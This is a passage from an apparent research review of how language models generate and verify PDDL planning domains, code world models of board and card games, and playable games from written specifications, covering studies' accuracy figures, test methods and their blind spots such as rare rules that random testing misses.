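Across eight domains, GPT-5-mini averaged 54% without feedback. Plan feedback alone raised this to 64% with random messages and 68% with search, while landmark feedback raised it to 71% with random messages and 72% with search. Search therefore made little difference on average. Random landmark messages produced the most perfect runs for this model, 35 out of 160 compared with 17 without feedback, but nearly four in five runs in that setting still had some detectable error.

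With both kinds of feedback and search, GPT-5-mini produced at least one perfect domain for every set of rules, though one Pac-Man domain took 20 attempts. Picking out the perfect domain requires the reference, because the scores come from comparing plans with it. The feedback plans and landmarks also come from the reference, so a person would have to supply them for a new domain. Writing ten plans, or stating that nobody gets through the door without the key, is less work than writing the rules in PDDL, but it checks only the rules that the person thinks of.

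People can also supply plans that should fail. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, tested repairs on 12 standard domains in which earlier researchers had randomly added or deleted preconditions and effects. Each domain came with plans that must succeed and plans that must fail at a particular step. For the broken block rule, "pick up A, put down A, stack A on B" would be a good example of a plan that must fail.

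A conventional program can search for the smallest set of changes to the planning rules that satisfies all the test plans. The resulting rules always pass the tests, but the changes are often the wrong ones. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher scored the changes using F₁, which combines the share of proposed changes that were correct with the share of necessary changes that were found. The program scored 0.49 out of 1. GLM 5.2, a language model, scored 0.87 without being given any test plans, by inferring the intended rules from the names of actions and predicates, but its repaired domains passed only 82% of the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was given the test plans, had the best pass rate among the language models at 92%, but passed just 6% of the tests in one domain.

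The program satisfies the tests without taking the author's intent into account, while the models are better at guessing that intent but worse at satisfying the tests. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher propose combining them but have not done so. The models are improving quickly, from 0.53 for the best 2025 model to 0.85 for the best 2026 model at default settings. But the domains are public, so the models may have memorized some of the answers. The researchers also excluded a domain with deliberately misleading names. A model that repairs rules to match their names would wrongly change an environment in which poison is meant to restore health.

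### Refinement without a reference

The most recent attempt, *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), needs no reference domain, list of predicates or human correction. Software first extracts relations from the description, such as "robot, at, room", and adds dictionary information about the words. A model then writes the actions one by one, while a syntax checker and a second model look for errors and duplicate predicates. Next, several planners try to solve one problem. If they all fail, two model agents propose fixes and debate them, and a third combines the results.

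Across ten domains, the resulting rules let a planner solve 95% of test problems with DeepSeek-v4-flash as the model and 93% with GPT-5-mini, compared with 53% and 71% for rules written in a single unassisted attempt. The system also beat a method that does use a reference for feedback, which scored 88% and 79%. On the hardest domain, a cocktail-making task called Barman, the system scored only 47% and 33%, but every other method scored zero.

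But "solved" here means that the planner found a plan under the generated rules, and that plan didn't have to be tested under the correct ones. The refinement loop has the same limitation, because it stops as soon as one planner finds a plan for one problem. If the generated rules wrongly let a robot hold two blocks at once, plans would be easier to find, so the error would make the rules more likely to pass both checks.

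Liu and colleagues also measured how many of the reference's preconditions and effects appeared in the generated rules. A model proposed the matches and two of the researchers verified them. Average coverage was between 97% and 99%. In the Movie domain, however, the generated rules solved every problem even though 15% of the reference's effects were missing. Some of those effects may not matter, but the solving rate would be the same if they did. Coverage also doesn't account for invented rules, because it measures only how much of the reference is present.

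The descriptions that Liu and colleagues gave the models also came from the reference domains. A model translated the PDDL into prose, and people checked the translation. This is a reasonable way to build a test, but it made the descriptions unusually complete and accurate. Someone describing a new environment might forget to mention a detail such as the key.

An acceptance test for a new domain therefore needs something that compares the rules with the request. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, used a model for this comparison. Their task is easier because a correct domain file already exists and GPT-4.1-mini only has to write the problem file. To pass, a file must parse, fit the domain and produce a valid plan, and a second copy of GPT-4.1-mini, acting as critic, must judge that it matches the description.

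On six domains involving time or numerical quantities, 73% of the files passed when the prompt included an example, but only 7% matched the reference. The 7% figure exaggerates the problem because the comparison allows almost no variation except in object names, so a correct file can fail to match. A more useful result comes from 24 files that the researchers read themselves, judging only whether each was faithful to the description. The critic had accepted 12 files, three of which were unfaithful, and rejected the other 12, eight of which were faithful.

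The critic and the researchers agreed on 13 of the 24 files, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.08, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The sample is small and GPT-4.1-mini is weak by current standards, so a newer critic may do much better. Rosa and colleagues also ran the system with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Acceptance was again often high, but agreement with the reference still varied, especially in the domains with time and numbers.

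## Rulebooks translated into code that a planner searches

Basic PDDL has no easy way to describe an opponent, a shuffled deck or a hand of cards that only one player can see, so for board and card games researchers have models write the rules as ordinary code. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the rulebooks of ten games and had it turn each into a program that a search algorithm could use to choose moves. Seven of the ten programs agreed with the real game on more than 99% of the transitions in a later test. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) showed that a planner can lose because its code is missing one rule, even when the code agrees with the real game on every transition checked.

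Researchers call such a program a code world model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 system by Dainese and colleagues that wrote Python simulators for 18 environments, each with only one agent and no hidden information.

### From rulebook to program

Gemini received the rulebook in prose, five recorded games between players who chose legal moves at random, and a list of functions to write. The main functions return the legal moves in a state, the state that follows a move, the player whose turn it is (or a code for "game over"), each player's reward, and what each player can see. Dice rolls and shuffles count as moves by an extra player called chance, so the rest of the program contains no randomness.

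Software also turns each transition in the recorded games into a unit test, a small check that runs the program on the recorded state and move. The test compares the program's next state, rewards, observations and legality of moves with the record, and it fails if any of them differ or the program crashes. When a test fails, Gemini receives its code, the failed test and the error message, and writes a new version. This repeats until the program passes every test or Gemini has been called 500 times.

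The simplest form of this loop is one long conversation. Lehrach and colleagues preferred to keep a tree of versions. An algorithm picks which version to revise next, favouring those that pass many tests and those it has rarely tried, so one bad revision doesn't ruin the whole attempt.

A planner then uses the finished program to run Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many continuations from the current position and records each possible move's average result. It tries promising moves more often as results come in, then plays the move it has tried most. Lehrach and colleagues' planner ran 1,000 simulations in the generated code before each move and sent only the chosen move to the real game.

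In card games, the planner also has to guess hidden information, so Gemini wrote another function that takes everything one player has seen and proposes a full history of the game, including the deal and the opponent's hidden moves. Software replays that history through the program and checks that the player would have seen the same things. In the main experiments, the recorded games Gemini used to write the code included all the hidden cards, but the planner had no access to them during play.

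### Ten games

Five of the ten games have no hidden information. Lehrach and colleagues invented four of the ten, so Gemini could not have memorised their code. To measure accuracy, they sampled 10,000 transitions from 100 newly played games in which some players moved at random and others used a planner with the true rules. They then played the generated programs against Gemini choosing its moves directly, and against the same planner running on the true rules.

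The table covers six of the games. Wins and losses are percentages of matches, averaged over moving first and moving second, and the remaining matches were draws.

| Game | New transitions correct | Wins–losses against Gemini | Share of wins by forfeit | Wins–losses against planner with true rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 99.93% | 100–0 | 100% | 7.5–92.5 |
| Connect Four | 100% | 100–0 | 1.5% | 48.5–51.5 |
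| Tic-tac-toe, 6×6 board | 100% | 91–8.5 | 0% | 62.5–37.5 |
| Small chess variant | 100% | 100–0 | 94.5% | 33.5–30 |
| Quadranto (a chase on a grid) | 100% | 83–13 | 10% | 8.5–5 |
| Hand of War (a card game) | 98.1% | 34–59 | 24% | 25.5–66.5 |

Lehrach and colleagues report that their method beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games, all except Hand of War. Many of the wins were forfeits, because the arena didn't list the legal moves and a player who tried an illegal one lost at once. Illegal moves caused almost all of Gemini's losses in backgammon and the small chess variant, so those results show that the generated code identified legal moves correctly, but they are weak evidence of how well the planner played.

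A better test of the generated code is to have a planner that uses it play against the same planner with the true rules. In most games the two planners were about equal. But in backgammon, the planner with generated rules lost more than nine games in ten, even though its code was right on 99.93% of the new transitions. Lehrach and colleagues write that neither side clearly won in any of the games without hidden information, and they don't discuss the backgammon result. The losses could be due to a rare error in the rules or to something else, such as code that ran too slowly.

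In Hand of War, the planner lost about 60% of its games to a player who picked legal moves at random, even though the code was right on 98% of transitions. Part of the problem may be the function that guesses hidden cards, which was right 94% of the time on new games.

The failure was more obvious in gin rummy. After 500 calls, Gemini's code was still right on only about 75% of new transitions, probably because the game ends with a long, multi-stage scoring procedure. The planner using this code still beat Gemini, but mainly because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of the games. Against the planner with the true rules, it forfeited 94%.

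Lehrach and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train small neural networks inside nine of the generated games, and all of these agents did better than a random player in the real games. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, used a smaller Gemini model to write only a program that checks whether a move is legal, again revising it with feedback from the game. This approach prevented every illegal move in 145 text games.

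### Where random games are a good enough test

Lehrach and colleagues measured accuracy partly on games played by skilled players, but only the five random games decided whether a program passed. Aguilar Martín asked whether passing such a test means the rules are good enough for a planner. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, OpenAI models wrote the code from a rulebook and a sample of random games, usually 40. The code passed if it matched the true game on every transition in that sample.

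Two small models each wrote five versions of each of three small games with complete rules: tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, the small chess variant, and Trike, in which players try to trap a shared pawn. Of the 30 programs, 23 passed the test, and all 23 also matched the true game in the positions that planners reached, apart from differences of less than one percentage point. For ordinary tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked all 5,478 reachable states and found no error that could affect a planner.

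Random games work well as a test here because they expose most errors in the code. If the code gets a piece's movement wrong, for example, some random game will almost certainly include that move. The test misses an error only when the rule involved matters to good players but hardly ever comes up when players move at random.

Such rules were hard to find. Aguilar Martín tried several variants of Connect Four, including one in which filling the top centre square wins, but the rules that strongly affected skilled play also decided at least 12% of random games. The small chess variant was more promising because its games last much longer when the players are good.

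### A tiebreak that random players rarely reach

The chess variant has a five-by-five board and three kinds of piece: a general, infantry and cavalry. The pieces move differently from those in ordinary chess, and a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Lehrach and colleagues published the game after the training cutoff of Aguilar Martín's models. When asked about the game's details, the model replied that it didn't know them.

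Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak. If both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. Without this rule, such a game would be a draw.

Random players seldom reach the limit, because one of them usually leaves a general open to capture. Out of 3,000 random games, 5.2% reached the limit, and only 2.5% reached it with unequal pieces, which is when the tiebreak decides the result. Skilled players protect their generals, and games between planners reached the limit 28% of the time in one measurement and 43% in another.

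Code without the tiebreak passes the test if none of the sampled games triggers it. To measure the effect of this omission, Aguilar Martín wrote a version without the tiebreak by hand and gave it to a planner. The opponent used the same planner with the complete rules, which also determined the outcome of each game. The planner without the tiebreak won 40.4% of 2,400 games, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the complete rules. The difference of 9.1 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 11.7.

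The losses occur because a planner whose code treats move 100 as a draw does not try to avoid being a piece behind at that point. Code without the rule still agreed with the true game on at least 98% of the states that planners visited. Positions at the limit with unequal pieces make up less than 1% of those states, and the average counts them the same as any other state even though they decide the game.

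This comparison isolates the effect of the tiebreak, but no model wrote the faulty rules. Aguilar Martín therefore repeated the comparison with GPT-5.4-mini, which wrote 20 programs from rules that omitted the tiebreak and 20 from the complete rules.

| Rules given to the model | Programs that passed | Win rate of those programs | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tiebreak | 9 of 20 | 34.5% | 15.4 |
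| Complete | 20 of 20 | 47.1% | 2.4 |

For all nine incomplete programs that passed, the sample of random games contained no tiebreak. The ten programs whose samples did contain one all failed, so the test worked whenever its sample included a tiebreak. The remaining program failed for an unrelated reason. The nine that passed did worse than the hand-written version, probably because they contained other small errors.

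### How much harm an omitted rule can do

The chance that a random test will miss a rule follows from basic probability. Let r be the chance that one random game triggers the rule. One game misses it with probability 1 − r, so N independent games all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. If they do, the faulty code passes and the planner suffers the playing cost, which is the drop in its win rate. If any game triggers the rule, the test rejects the code and there is no cost. On average, then:

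expected harm = playing cost × (1 − r)ᴺ

For the tiebreak, r is 0.0253 and the harm to play from missing the rule is 0.091. With 40 games, the chance of missing the rule is 0.9747⁴⁰, or about 36%, so the expected harm is 0.091 × 0.36 ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points. With 200 games, the chance falls to about 0.6% and the expected harm to 0.05 percentage points. In the repeat with GPT-5.4-mini, ten of the 20 samples lacked the tiebreak, which roughly fits the formula's prediction of about seven.

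Five random games, the number Lehrach and colleagues used, would miss this tiebreak 88% of the time. Playing more games would help, and it takes little compute because random play needs no language model and no search. But rarer rules require many more games. A 95% chance of seeing the tiebreak takes 117 games, while the same chance of seeing a rule that comes up once in a thousand games takes about 3,000.

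Changing the move limit can sharply raise the risk because it affects how often the tiebreak is used. The figures below use Aguilar Martín's measured values of r and assume the playing cost stays at 0.091.

| Move limit | Random games decided by the tiebreak | Chance that 40 games miss it | Expected harm, 40 games | Expected harm, 200 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.7% | 1% | 0.1 points | almost 0 |
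| 100 | 2.5% | 36% | 3.3 points | 0.05 points |
| 140 | 0.7% | 77% | 7.0 points | 2.4 points |

The assumption that the missing rule has a constant effect is only approximately true. Aguilar Martín supports it by showing that planners reached the move limit about equally often when it was 30, 60 or 100 moves, while random players reached it far less often as it rose. The effect also depends on the opponent. A stronger player might exploit the missing rule more, or might win before it matters.

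The formula also assumes that each program faces one fixed set of games. Retrying on new sets until the code passes makes the test much weaker than its sample size suggests. In another experiment, the model got a new set of 120 games after each failed attempt, and the process stopped as soon as the code passed. A single set misses the tiebreak only 4.6% of the time, but the chance that at least one of seven sets misses it is about 28%. Six of 20 programs from the smaller model passed this way without the tiebreak rule.

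A more basic limitation is that nobody can know r for a rule they don't know is missing. The formula is useful for working out the rarest rule a test could detect, but it can't estimate the harm in a particular generated game. It also doesn't cover cases where the sample includes the rule but the model still doesn't learn it.

### More examples did not restore the rule

Aguilar Martín expected that showing the model some games decided by the tiebreak might fix the code. Adding games by skilled players exposed the error, since the code no longer agreed with every transition, but the model didn't work out the missing rule. It also failed when given 54 real transitions that showed the tiebreak and 12 rounds of correction, and so did a larger model.

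Aguilar Martín constructed 120 positions that demonstrated the tiebreak but could not arise in a real game. Given these examples, the larger model broke parts of the code that had been correct, and accuracy fell to 0.4%. When the model received the complete rules, it wrote the tiebreak correctly on the first attempt.

Each of these repairs was run only once, but a larger experiment had the same result. Two models wrote a total of 120 programs. They started from 40, 120 or 200 random games and received fresh games during correction. None of the programs contained the tiebreak.

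A bug in the experiment was part of the explanation. The error messages cut off the description of each failure after 200 characters and never showed the expected result. The initial prompt showed only the first 30 transitions, but the tiebreak can't occur before move 100, so the models had almost no evidence of the rule. Aguilar Martín fixed the messages so that they showed, for example, that a player should have received 1 point and the code gave 0. In 12 new runs, the models still didn't add the rule. Nine of the resulting programs got everything else right and stalled at about 99.9% accuracy.

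Aguilar Martín concludes that the models translate rules they are given but don't infer missing ones. As with the key-room logs, any learner would need prior knowledge to supply a rule that never appears in the sample. But the models also failed to learn rules that did appear in the examples, and that failure is specific to the models tested. Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet also failed in small trials, though newer models may do better.

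One trial suggests another reading, because Claude considered the mismatching positions and decided that its draw at the move limit "already matched the specification". If the incomplete rules did call for a draw, the models had to overrule an instruction because of a few examples, rather than fill a gap. Many programmers would also hesitate to overrule an instruction on that basis.

Gemini supplied missing rules in Lehrach and colleagues' bargaining game. The rulebook contains only general advice about negotiation, such as being patient and staying polite, but Gemini's code ends the game after ten offers and gives both players nothing if they reach that limit. Gemini may have inferred these rules from the recorded games or remembered them from the original program, which is public. For a new game, only the recordings would be available.

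### Errors about what players know

A test can also miss a rule because it never runs the part of the program where that rule applies. Aguilar Martín changed tic-tac-toe so that neither player can see the centre square, then left this out of the rules. GPT-5.4's code was still right on 100% of transitions, but its function for what the players see was right only 2% of the time, because it showed them the centre. The transition test compares full states and never runs that function, so no number of games would expose the error.

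A separate test can check what players see and what they should infer from it, but random games can mislead that test too. To prove this, Aguilar Martín invented a game called Beacon. Each of the two players has a secret type, 0 or 1. They take turns for eight rounds, and on each turn only one of two moves is safe, depending on the player's type and how many turns that player has taken. The other move loses immediately. If both survive, each guesses the other's type, and a player who is right beats one who is wrong.

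A competent player always survives, since players know their own type. The guess is also easy, because a single safe move reveals the type of the player who made it. Two competent players therefore always draw. Random players almost never get to the guess, because each must first make eight safe moves, and the probability that both do is (1/2)¹⁶, or one in 65,536.

Aguilar Martín then wrote a faulty inference function by hand. It works correctly until the final guess, where it returns the opposite type. In 2,000 random games, none of its 8,156 answers was wrong, so it passed the test. A player using it then lost all 1,200 games against an opponent with the correct function.

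Random testing would need about 196,000 games for a 95% chance of reaching the final guess at least once. Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a trusted player, a planner running on the correct version of Beacon. That game reached the guess and exposed four wrong answers, so the test rejected the faulty function. The faulty program had no part in choosing the moves. If it had, it might have steered play away from the place where its error shows.

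A search through the true game, starting with its deepest positions, also found the error after 17 states. Beacon is unusually easy to search because every unsafe move ends the game. In an ordinary game, the number of positions would grow too fast for this kind of search. Both Beacon and its error are artificial, so the example proves that such failures are possible but not that they are common. In two small poker games, Aguilar Martín found that random play covered almost every situation that mattered.

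### Finding a reference for a new game

The trusted player in Beacon and the random-play tests both need a correct copy of the game. Even Lehrach and colleagues' recorded games came from existing implementations. Correct copies already exist for famous games, but anyone who had one for a new game would not need the generated code.

Carter Wendelken, one of the researchers on the DeepMind project, acknowledges this in Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026), a transcript of a talk. Wendelken says games suit the method because researchers have the true version or can create it. For a game that a user makes up, Wendelken imagines the user playing a few turns with the system and correcting its mistakes, which would make the user the reference.

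Researchers have also tried to check generated code without a true copy of the game. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had a leading model read each game's rules and write about five short playthroughs, including wins, draws at a move limit and illegal moves. The generated code had to reproduce these playthroughs. Across seven games, code written by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, passed 98% of the checks on its structure and 85% of those during random play, but only 34% of those against the playthroughs. Its code for gin rummy passed none of the playthrough checks.

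These playthroughs catch errors that running the code does not. But Serapio and colleagues warn that the playthroughs may be wrong or incomplete, so some failures may not be due to errors in the code. The playthroughs also come from the same description as the code. If that description omits the tiebreak, a model writing a playthrough that ends at move 100 would probably call it a draw too.

In another approach, the designer states invariants, conditions that must hold in every state, such as a shop's stock never falling below zero. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, accept a program if it runs without breaking any of them, with an optional review by a second model. They say explicitly that this doesn't show the rules are correct. When a weak model with 3 billion parameters wrote the code, every program passed, but none was right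 in every case they checked. Invariants, like hand-written test plans, cover only the rules the designer thinks of, and a designer who remembered the tiebreak could add it to the rules directly.

Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini write five programs for each game with hidden information, then held a tournament between planners using those programs, with one of the programs standing in for the real game. They discarded programs whose planners did much worse than the best one. This can remove a bad program when the others are better, but five programs written from the same incomplete rulebook are likely to leave out the same rule, and a tournament among them would not reveal the omission.

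A person could still supply the missing judgement without writing the game, by having planners play each other in the generated code and looking at how the games end. At the rates Aguilar Martín measured, there is at least a 96% chance that one or more of ten such games of the small chess variant would reach the move limit. The designer would then see that the program counts this as a draw and could ask whether that was the intention, especially if one side had more pieces left. This would not catch every error because, as Beacon shows, faulty code may keep planners away from its errors. Neither Lehrach and colleagues nor Aguilar Martín tested how often people notice a missing rule this way.

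## Playable games generated from written specifications

Someone who invents a game can write a specification of its rules and use it as the reference for generated code. Researchers have had models turn specifications into games, first in languages designed for games and later in ordinary code. Most of the games now run, but they implement rules and endings much less reliably.

### A maze that nobody can win

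Hu, Zhao and Liu (2024), in *Game Generation via Large Language Models*, used VGDL (Video Game Description Language), a restricted language for simple arcade games. A VGDL file lists the objects, the letters that stand for them on the map, what happens when two objects collide, and what ends the game. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's small Gemma 7B for a maze in which the player has to reach a goal. In VGDL, touching the goal normally removes it, and the player wins when no goals are left. The collision rule should read:

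```
goal avatar > killSprite
```

In VGDL, `killSprite` removes whichever object comes first in the line. The models wrote `avatar goal > killSprite`, which is valid but removes the avatar (the player's character) and leaves the goal in place, so nobody can win. Even when the prompt explained the language and included example games, GPT-4 made this mistake in ten games out of ten, and the game engine accepted all ten files.

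When the researchers asked what the line meant, the model typically answered that the line removes the goal. When they pointed out the mistake, the model accepted the correction but didn't repair the rule, and suggested that a designer might have wanted the player to disappear.

Hu and colleagues added a command to the language, `removeSprite`, that removes the second object in the line, so the models' preferred word order gave the right result. Without the command, the three models had produced no correct games in 150 attempts. With it and the fullest prompt, GPT-4 got all ten games right. The fix is sensible, but the researchers could make it only because they had already found the error.

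### What a grammar guarantees

A grammar lists the ways in which the symbols of a language may be combined. It guarantees form, so a program that follows it has no missing brackets or unknown commands. It doesn't guarantee meaning. Ludii, a language that describes over 1,000 games, most of them board games, has this ending rule for tic-tac-toe:

```
(end (if (is Line 3) (result Mover Win)))
```

The grammar requires only that a whole number follow `Line`. A rule with a 4 there is grammatical even for a three-by-three board, where it would make winning impossible.

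Small models still had trouble writing games in valid syntax. In *Grammar-based Game Description Generation using Large Language Models* (2024), Tanaka and Simo-Serra had Llama3-8B write Ludii games from short descriptions. Ludii's full grammar is nearly twice as long as the model's context window, so the model first writes only the grammar rules that the game needs. Software discards any that aren't in the official grammar and looks for terms that the remaining rules leave undefined. It then shows the model the official rules for those terms, and the model picks the ones it needs.

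Next, the model writes the game. A parser, a program that checks text against a grammar, keeps everything up to the first error and lists the symbols that could come next. The model chooses one of them and rewrites the rest, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds.

On 100 test games, the share that compiled, meaning the Ludii engine could load them, rose from 27% with direct prompting to 64% with this method. Also training the model on other Ludii games raised it to 72%. The share of playable games in the same three setups was 26%, 57% and 70%.

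Tanaka and Simo-Serra also measured how far each game was from the intended one, on a scale where 0 means no measurable difference and every unplayable game counts as 1. The best method averaged 0.33. The 30% of games that were unplayable account for about 0.30 of that, so the playable ones must have averaged only about 0.05. By this measure, the playable games closely resembled the intended ones. However, the measure compares general features of the rules and statistics from random play, so a single wrong rule might barely affect it.

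### Board games in Python

*Boardwalk* (Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) cites the 72% figure as a reason to abandon specialized game languages. The researchers asked for Python instead, because models have seen far more of it than of Ludii. They chose twelve board games, six famous and six obscure, and disguised them all. Tic-tac-toe, for example, became "Peridot", with the letters A and V as pieces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o each wrote every game in three ways: without a framework, inside a framework that handles the board and the turns, and by adapting the first version to the framework.

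The researchers then played at least one round of each of the 108 programs. They found no errors in 42 (38.9%), while 26 (24.1%) were unplayable. The other 40 were playable but had at least one error. Claude did best, with 20 error-free programs out of 36 and none that were unplayable. The framework was meant to simplify the task, but only 10 of the 36 programs written directly for it were error-free, compared with 19 of the 36 that the models wrote freely.

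| Type of error | Programs affected (of 108) |
|---|---|
| Illegal moves allowed or legal moves refused | 34 |
| Wrong ending or wrong winner | 29 |
| Wrong side effects, such as captures | 21 |
| Python errors | 17 |
| Wrong board or starting position | 15 |
| Misuse of the framework | 12 |
| Wrong turn order | 11 |

The most common problems were in how the programs handled moves and endings. In Nine Men's Morris, for example, players first take turns placing pieces on an empty board, and only later move and capture them. Several programs by DeepSeek and GPT-4o declared the game over after the first move because the opponent had no pieces, even though the opponent had not yet had a turn to place any.

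Most versions of checkers ignored the rule that a player who can capture must do so. The prompts stated this rule, though Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may have been unclear. This error is harder to notice than a game that ends immediately, because a tester who captures whenever possible won't discover that the program allows other moves. Like random-play tests of generated code, a round or two of human play can miss errors in rules that rarely affect the game, so the true share of error-free programs may be below 38.9%.

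### Specifications that cover every detail

Models can misinterpret a short rulebook. *Spec2Game* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) leaves much less room for this by using specifications that run to several pages even for Snake. It covers 15 families of small games, from Snake and Tetris to a five-room adventure. Each family has one basic task and nine variants with a changed rule, which makes 150 tasks. Fourteen models produced 3,330 projects in total. All 14 attempted the basic tasks, and six attempted the full set.

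The specification for Snake changes the familiar rule about walls. A snake that leaves through the top or bottom of the grid reappears on the opposite side, but the left and right walls kill it. A model that relies on memory might write one of the usual versions, in which either all four walls kill the snake or none do.

Six automatic checks measure executability. The code must be valid, find its graphics library, open a window, read the player's input, keep running for about five seconds and close when told to. With no keys pressed, the snake moves right at eight squares a second, so it reaches the right wall of the 30-square grid within five seconds. The program passes whether the snake dies there or reappears on the left.

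For faithfulness, the researchers broke the 15 basic specifications into 537 checkpoints. Software runs the game with prepared inputs and records what happens, and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family scores each checkpoint 0, 1 or 2 from the record and, where necessary, the code. The judge also looks for invented rules. Each of five components receives the score

100 × max(0, r − p/3)

where r is the share of the available points that the game earned and p, from 0 to 3, is the severity of anything the model added. The average of the five is the faithfulness score.

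Of the 630 projects for the basic tasks, 387 passed all six run checks, but 87 of those scored below 60 for faithfulness to the specification. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest executability score of the 14 models, 99.3, but scored only 58.4 for faithfulness. Qwen3.8 Max had the highest faithfulness score, 72.9, and scored 73.3 for executability.

| Component of faithfulness | Basic tasks, 14 models | All 150 tasks, six models |
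|---|---|---|
| Game elements | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| Changes over time | 65.8 | 63.5 |
| Player's actions | 63.8 | 65.1 |
| Rules and mechanisms | 45.6 | 44.4 |
| Goals and endings | 44.0 | 44.1 |

The models usually put the right objects in the game but got their behaviour wrong. A game can score 45 even if more than half of its rules are right, because the penalty for additions is heavy. A project that earns 80% of the points for its rules but adds one small behaviour that isn't in the specification scores 47. The judge also gives zero for a behaviour that the recorded run never showed. Endings are hard to reach with a short list of inputs, so some of the low scores may be due to the test rather than the game.

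Five people assessed some of the same projects. Their ranking of 243 projects by overall faithfulness had a correlation of 0.78 with the automatic ranking, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was highest for endings, at 0.81, and only 0.55 for rules. The questions also covered the games' appearance, and the assessors said they could not answer 37% of them from the evidence they had. On the faithfulness questions that all five answered, their agreement with each other was only 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

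In a separate test with three models, replacing a minimal description with the full specification raised the average overall score from 50.6 to 68.6. Adding a checklist of the behaviours the evaluation would check left it at 68.4. With the full specification, the models seem to have had the information they needed but failed to put it into the code.

These scores probably understate what the models can do, because Cai and colleagues switched off reasoning and never let a model run its own game or see an error message. A coding agent would normally run the game and see any errors, so it would soon notice a crash. But to notice that hitting a side wall in Snake doesn't kill the snake, it would have to steer into one and compare the result with the specification.

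### Testing one rule at a time

The obvious way to automate that comparison is to have an agent play the game with the specification in hand. The trouble is that an agent has to be good at a game to reach its later rules. GameGen-Verifier avoids this by setting up each situation directly. Jia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *GameGen-Verifier*, have a model split the specification into "keypoints", each with a starting situation, a short action and an expected result. For the Snake game above, one keypoint could be:

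- **Starting situation:** the snake's head is in the top row and the snake is moving up.
- **Action:** let the game run for one step.
- **Expected result:** the head is in the bottom row of the same column, and the game is still going.

The form comes from Hoare logic, a method from 1969 for reasoning about programs. The test then proceeds as follows:

1. A model reads the game's source code to find the variables that hold the snake's position, its direction and so on.
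2. It turns the keypoint into one or more concrete tests, with exact values for those variables. It revises any test that wouldn't give a clear result.
3. Software starts a fresh copy of the game and overwrites the variables, which puts the snake in the top row without anyone steering it there.
4. The software carries out the action and collects screenshots and logs.
5. A model that can read images compares them with the expected result. Where possible, ordinary code checks the values too.
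6. If the test fails, the requirement it came from fails, along with any requirement that depends on it. All other requirements pass.

The tests don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time.

Jia and colleagues tested GameGen-Verifier on 100 browser games written by Claude Opus 4.6. Three experts played each game and decided by majority vote which requirements it failed to meet. Using GPT-5.4, GameGen-Verifier matched the experts' verdicts on 92.2% of requirements and took about seven minutes on average. An agent that played the game and judged every requirement matched them on 58.8% and took about two hours. The researchers don't report the monetary cost of either method.

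The agreement figure overstates how well the tool finds faults. All its errors were requirements that it passed and the experts failed, and these made up 8.8% of the requirements it passed. It disagreed with the experts on about 8 of every 100 requirements. Together, these figures imply that it failed about 11 of every 100 while the experts failed about 19. By this estimate, it caught about six in ten of the faults that people found by playing. A tool that passed everything would have agreed with the experts about 81% of the time.

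The comparison with the playing agent also depends on how each handles requirements it hasn't tested. The agent could mark a requirement "unverified", which counted as a disagreement, whereas GameGen-Verifier passes any requirement that no test has contradicted. When the agent passed a requirement, it was right 96.8% of the time, compared with 91.2% for GameGen-Verifier.

A test that sets the game's state directly can also miss that the game can't be won. GPT-4's vending-machine game, in which the player can't afford a snack, would pass a test that gives the player two dollars and presses the button. Somebody has to start from the beginning and try to buy a snack to find the fault.

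People had also improved the specifications beforehand. GPT-5.4 chose popular commercial games whose rules were clear enough to describe in words, searched for information about them and drafted the specifications. Human annotators then removed ambiguities and spelled out rules that the drafts had only implied. The 92.2% agreement was therefore measured on specifications that people had already made complete enough to test. GameGen-Verifier has no keypoint for a rule that is missing from the specification.

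### Games small enough to check completely

In some games, software can check every outcome. Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024), in *Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios*, had models formalise situations in which two people each choose between two actions at the same time. Only four outcomes are possible. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate (C) or defect (D). In Prolog, a language for writing logical rules, its payoffs look like this:

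```
payoff('C', 'C', 3, 3).
payoff('C', 'D', 0, 5).
payoff('D', 'C', 5, 0).
payoff('D', 'D', 1, 1).
```

The last two numbers in each line are what the two players receive. A player receives more by defecting, whatever the other player does. If a model swaps the 3s and the 5s, the game becomes the stag hunt, in which the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate.

The system, called GAMA, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o a worked example and 110 descriptions of five such games. Half of the descriptions stated the payoffs as numbers, and half gave them only in words, such as minor sentences for two prisoners who stay silent. Each program the models wrote went through three checks.

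First, a Prolog solver loaded the program and sent any error back to the model, along with the faulty line. This check caught places where GPT-4o had used comment marks from other programming languages or had not marked special characters as plain text. GPT-4o usually fixed these errors on the next attempt, and Claude made none of them.

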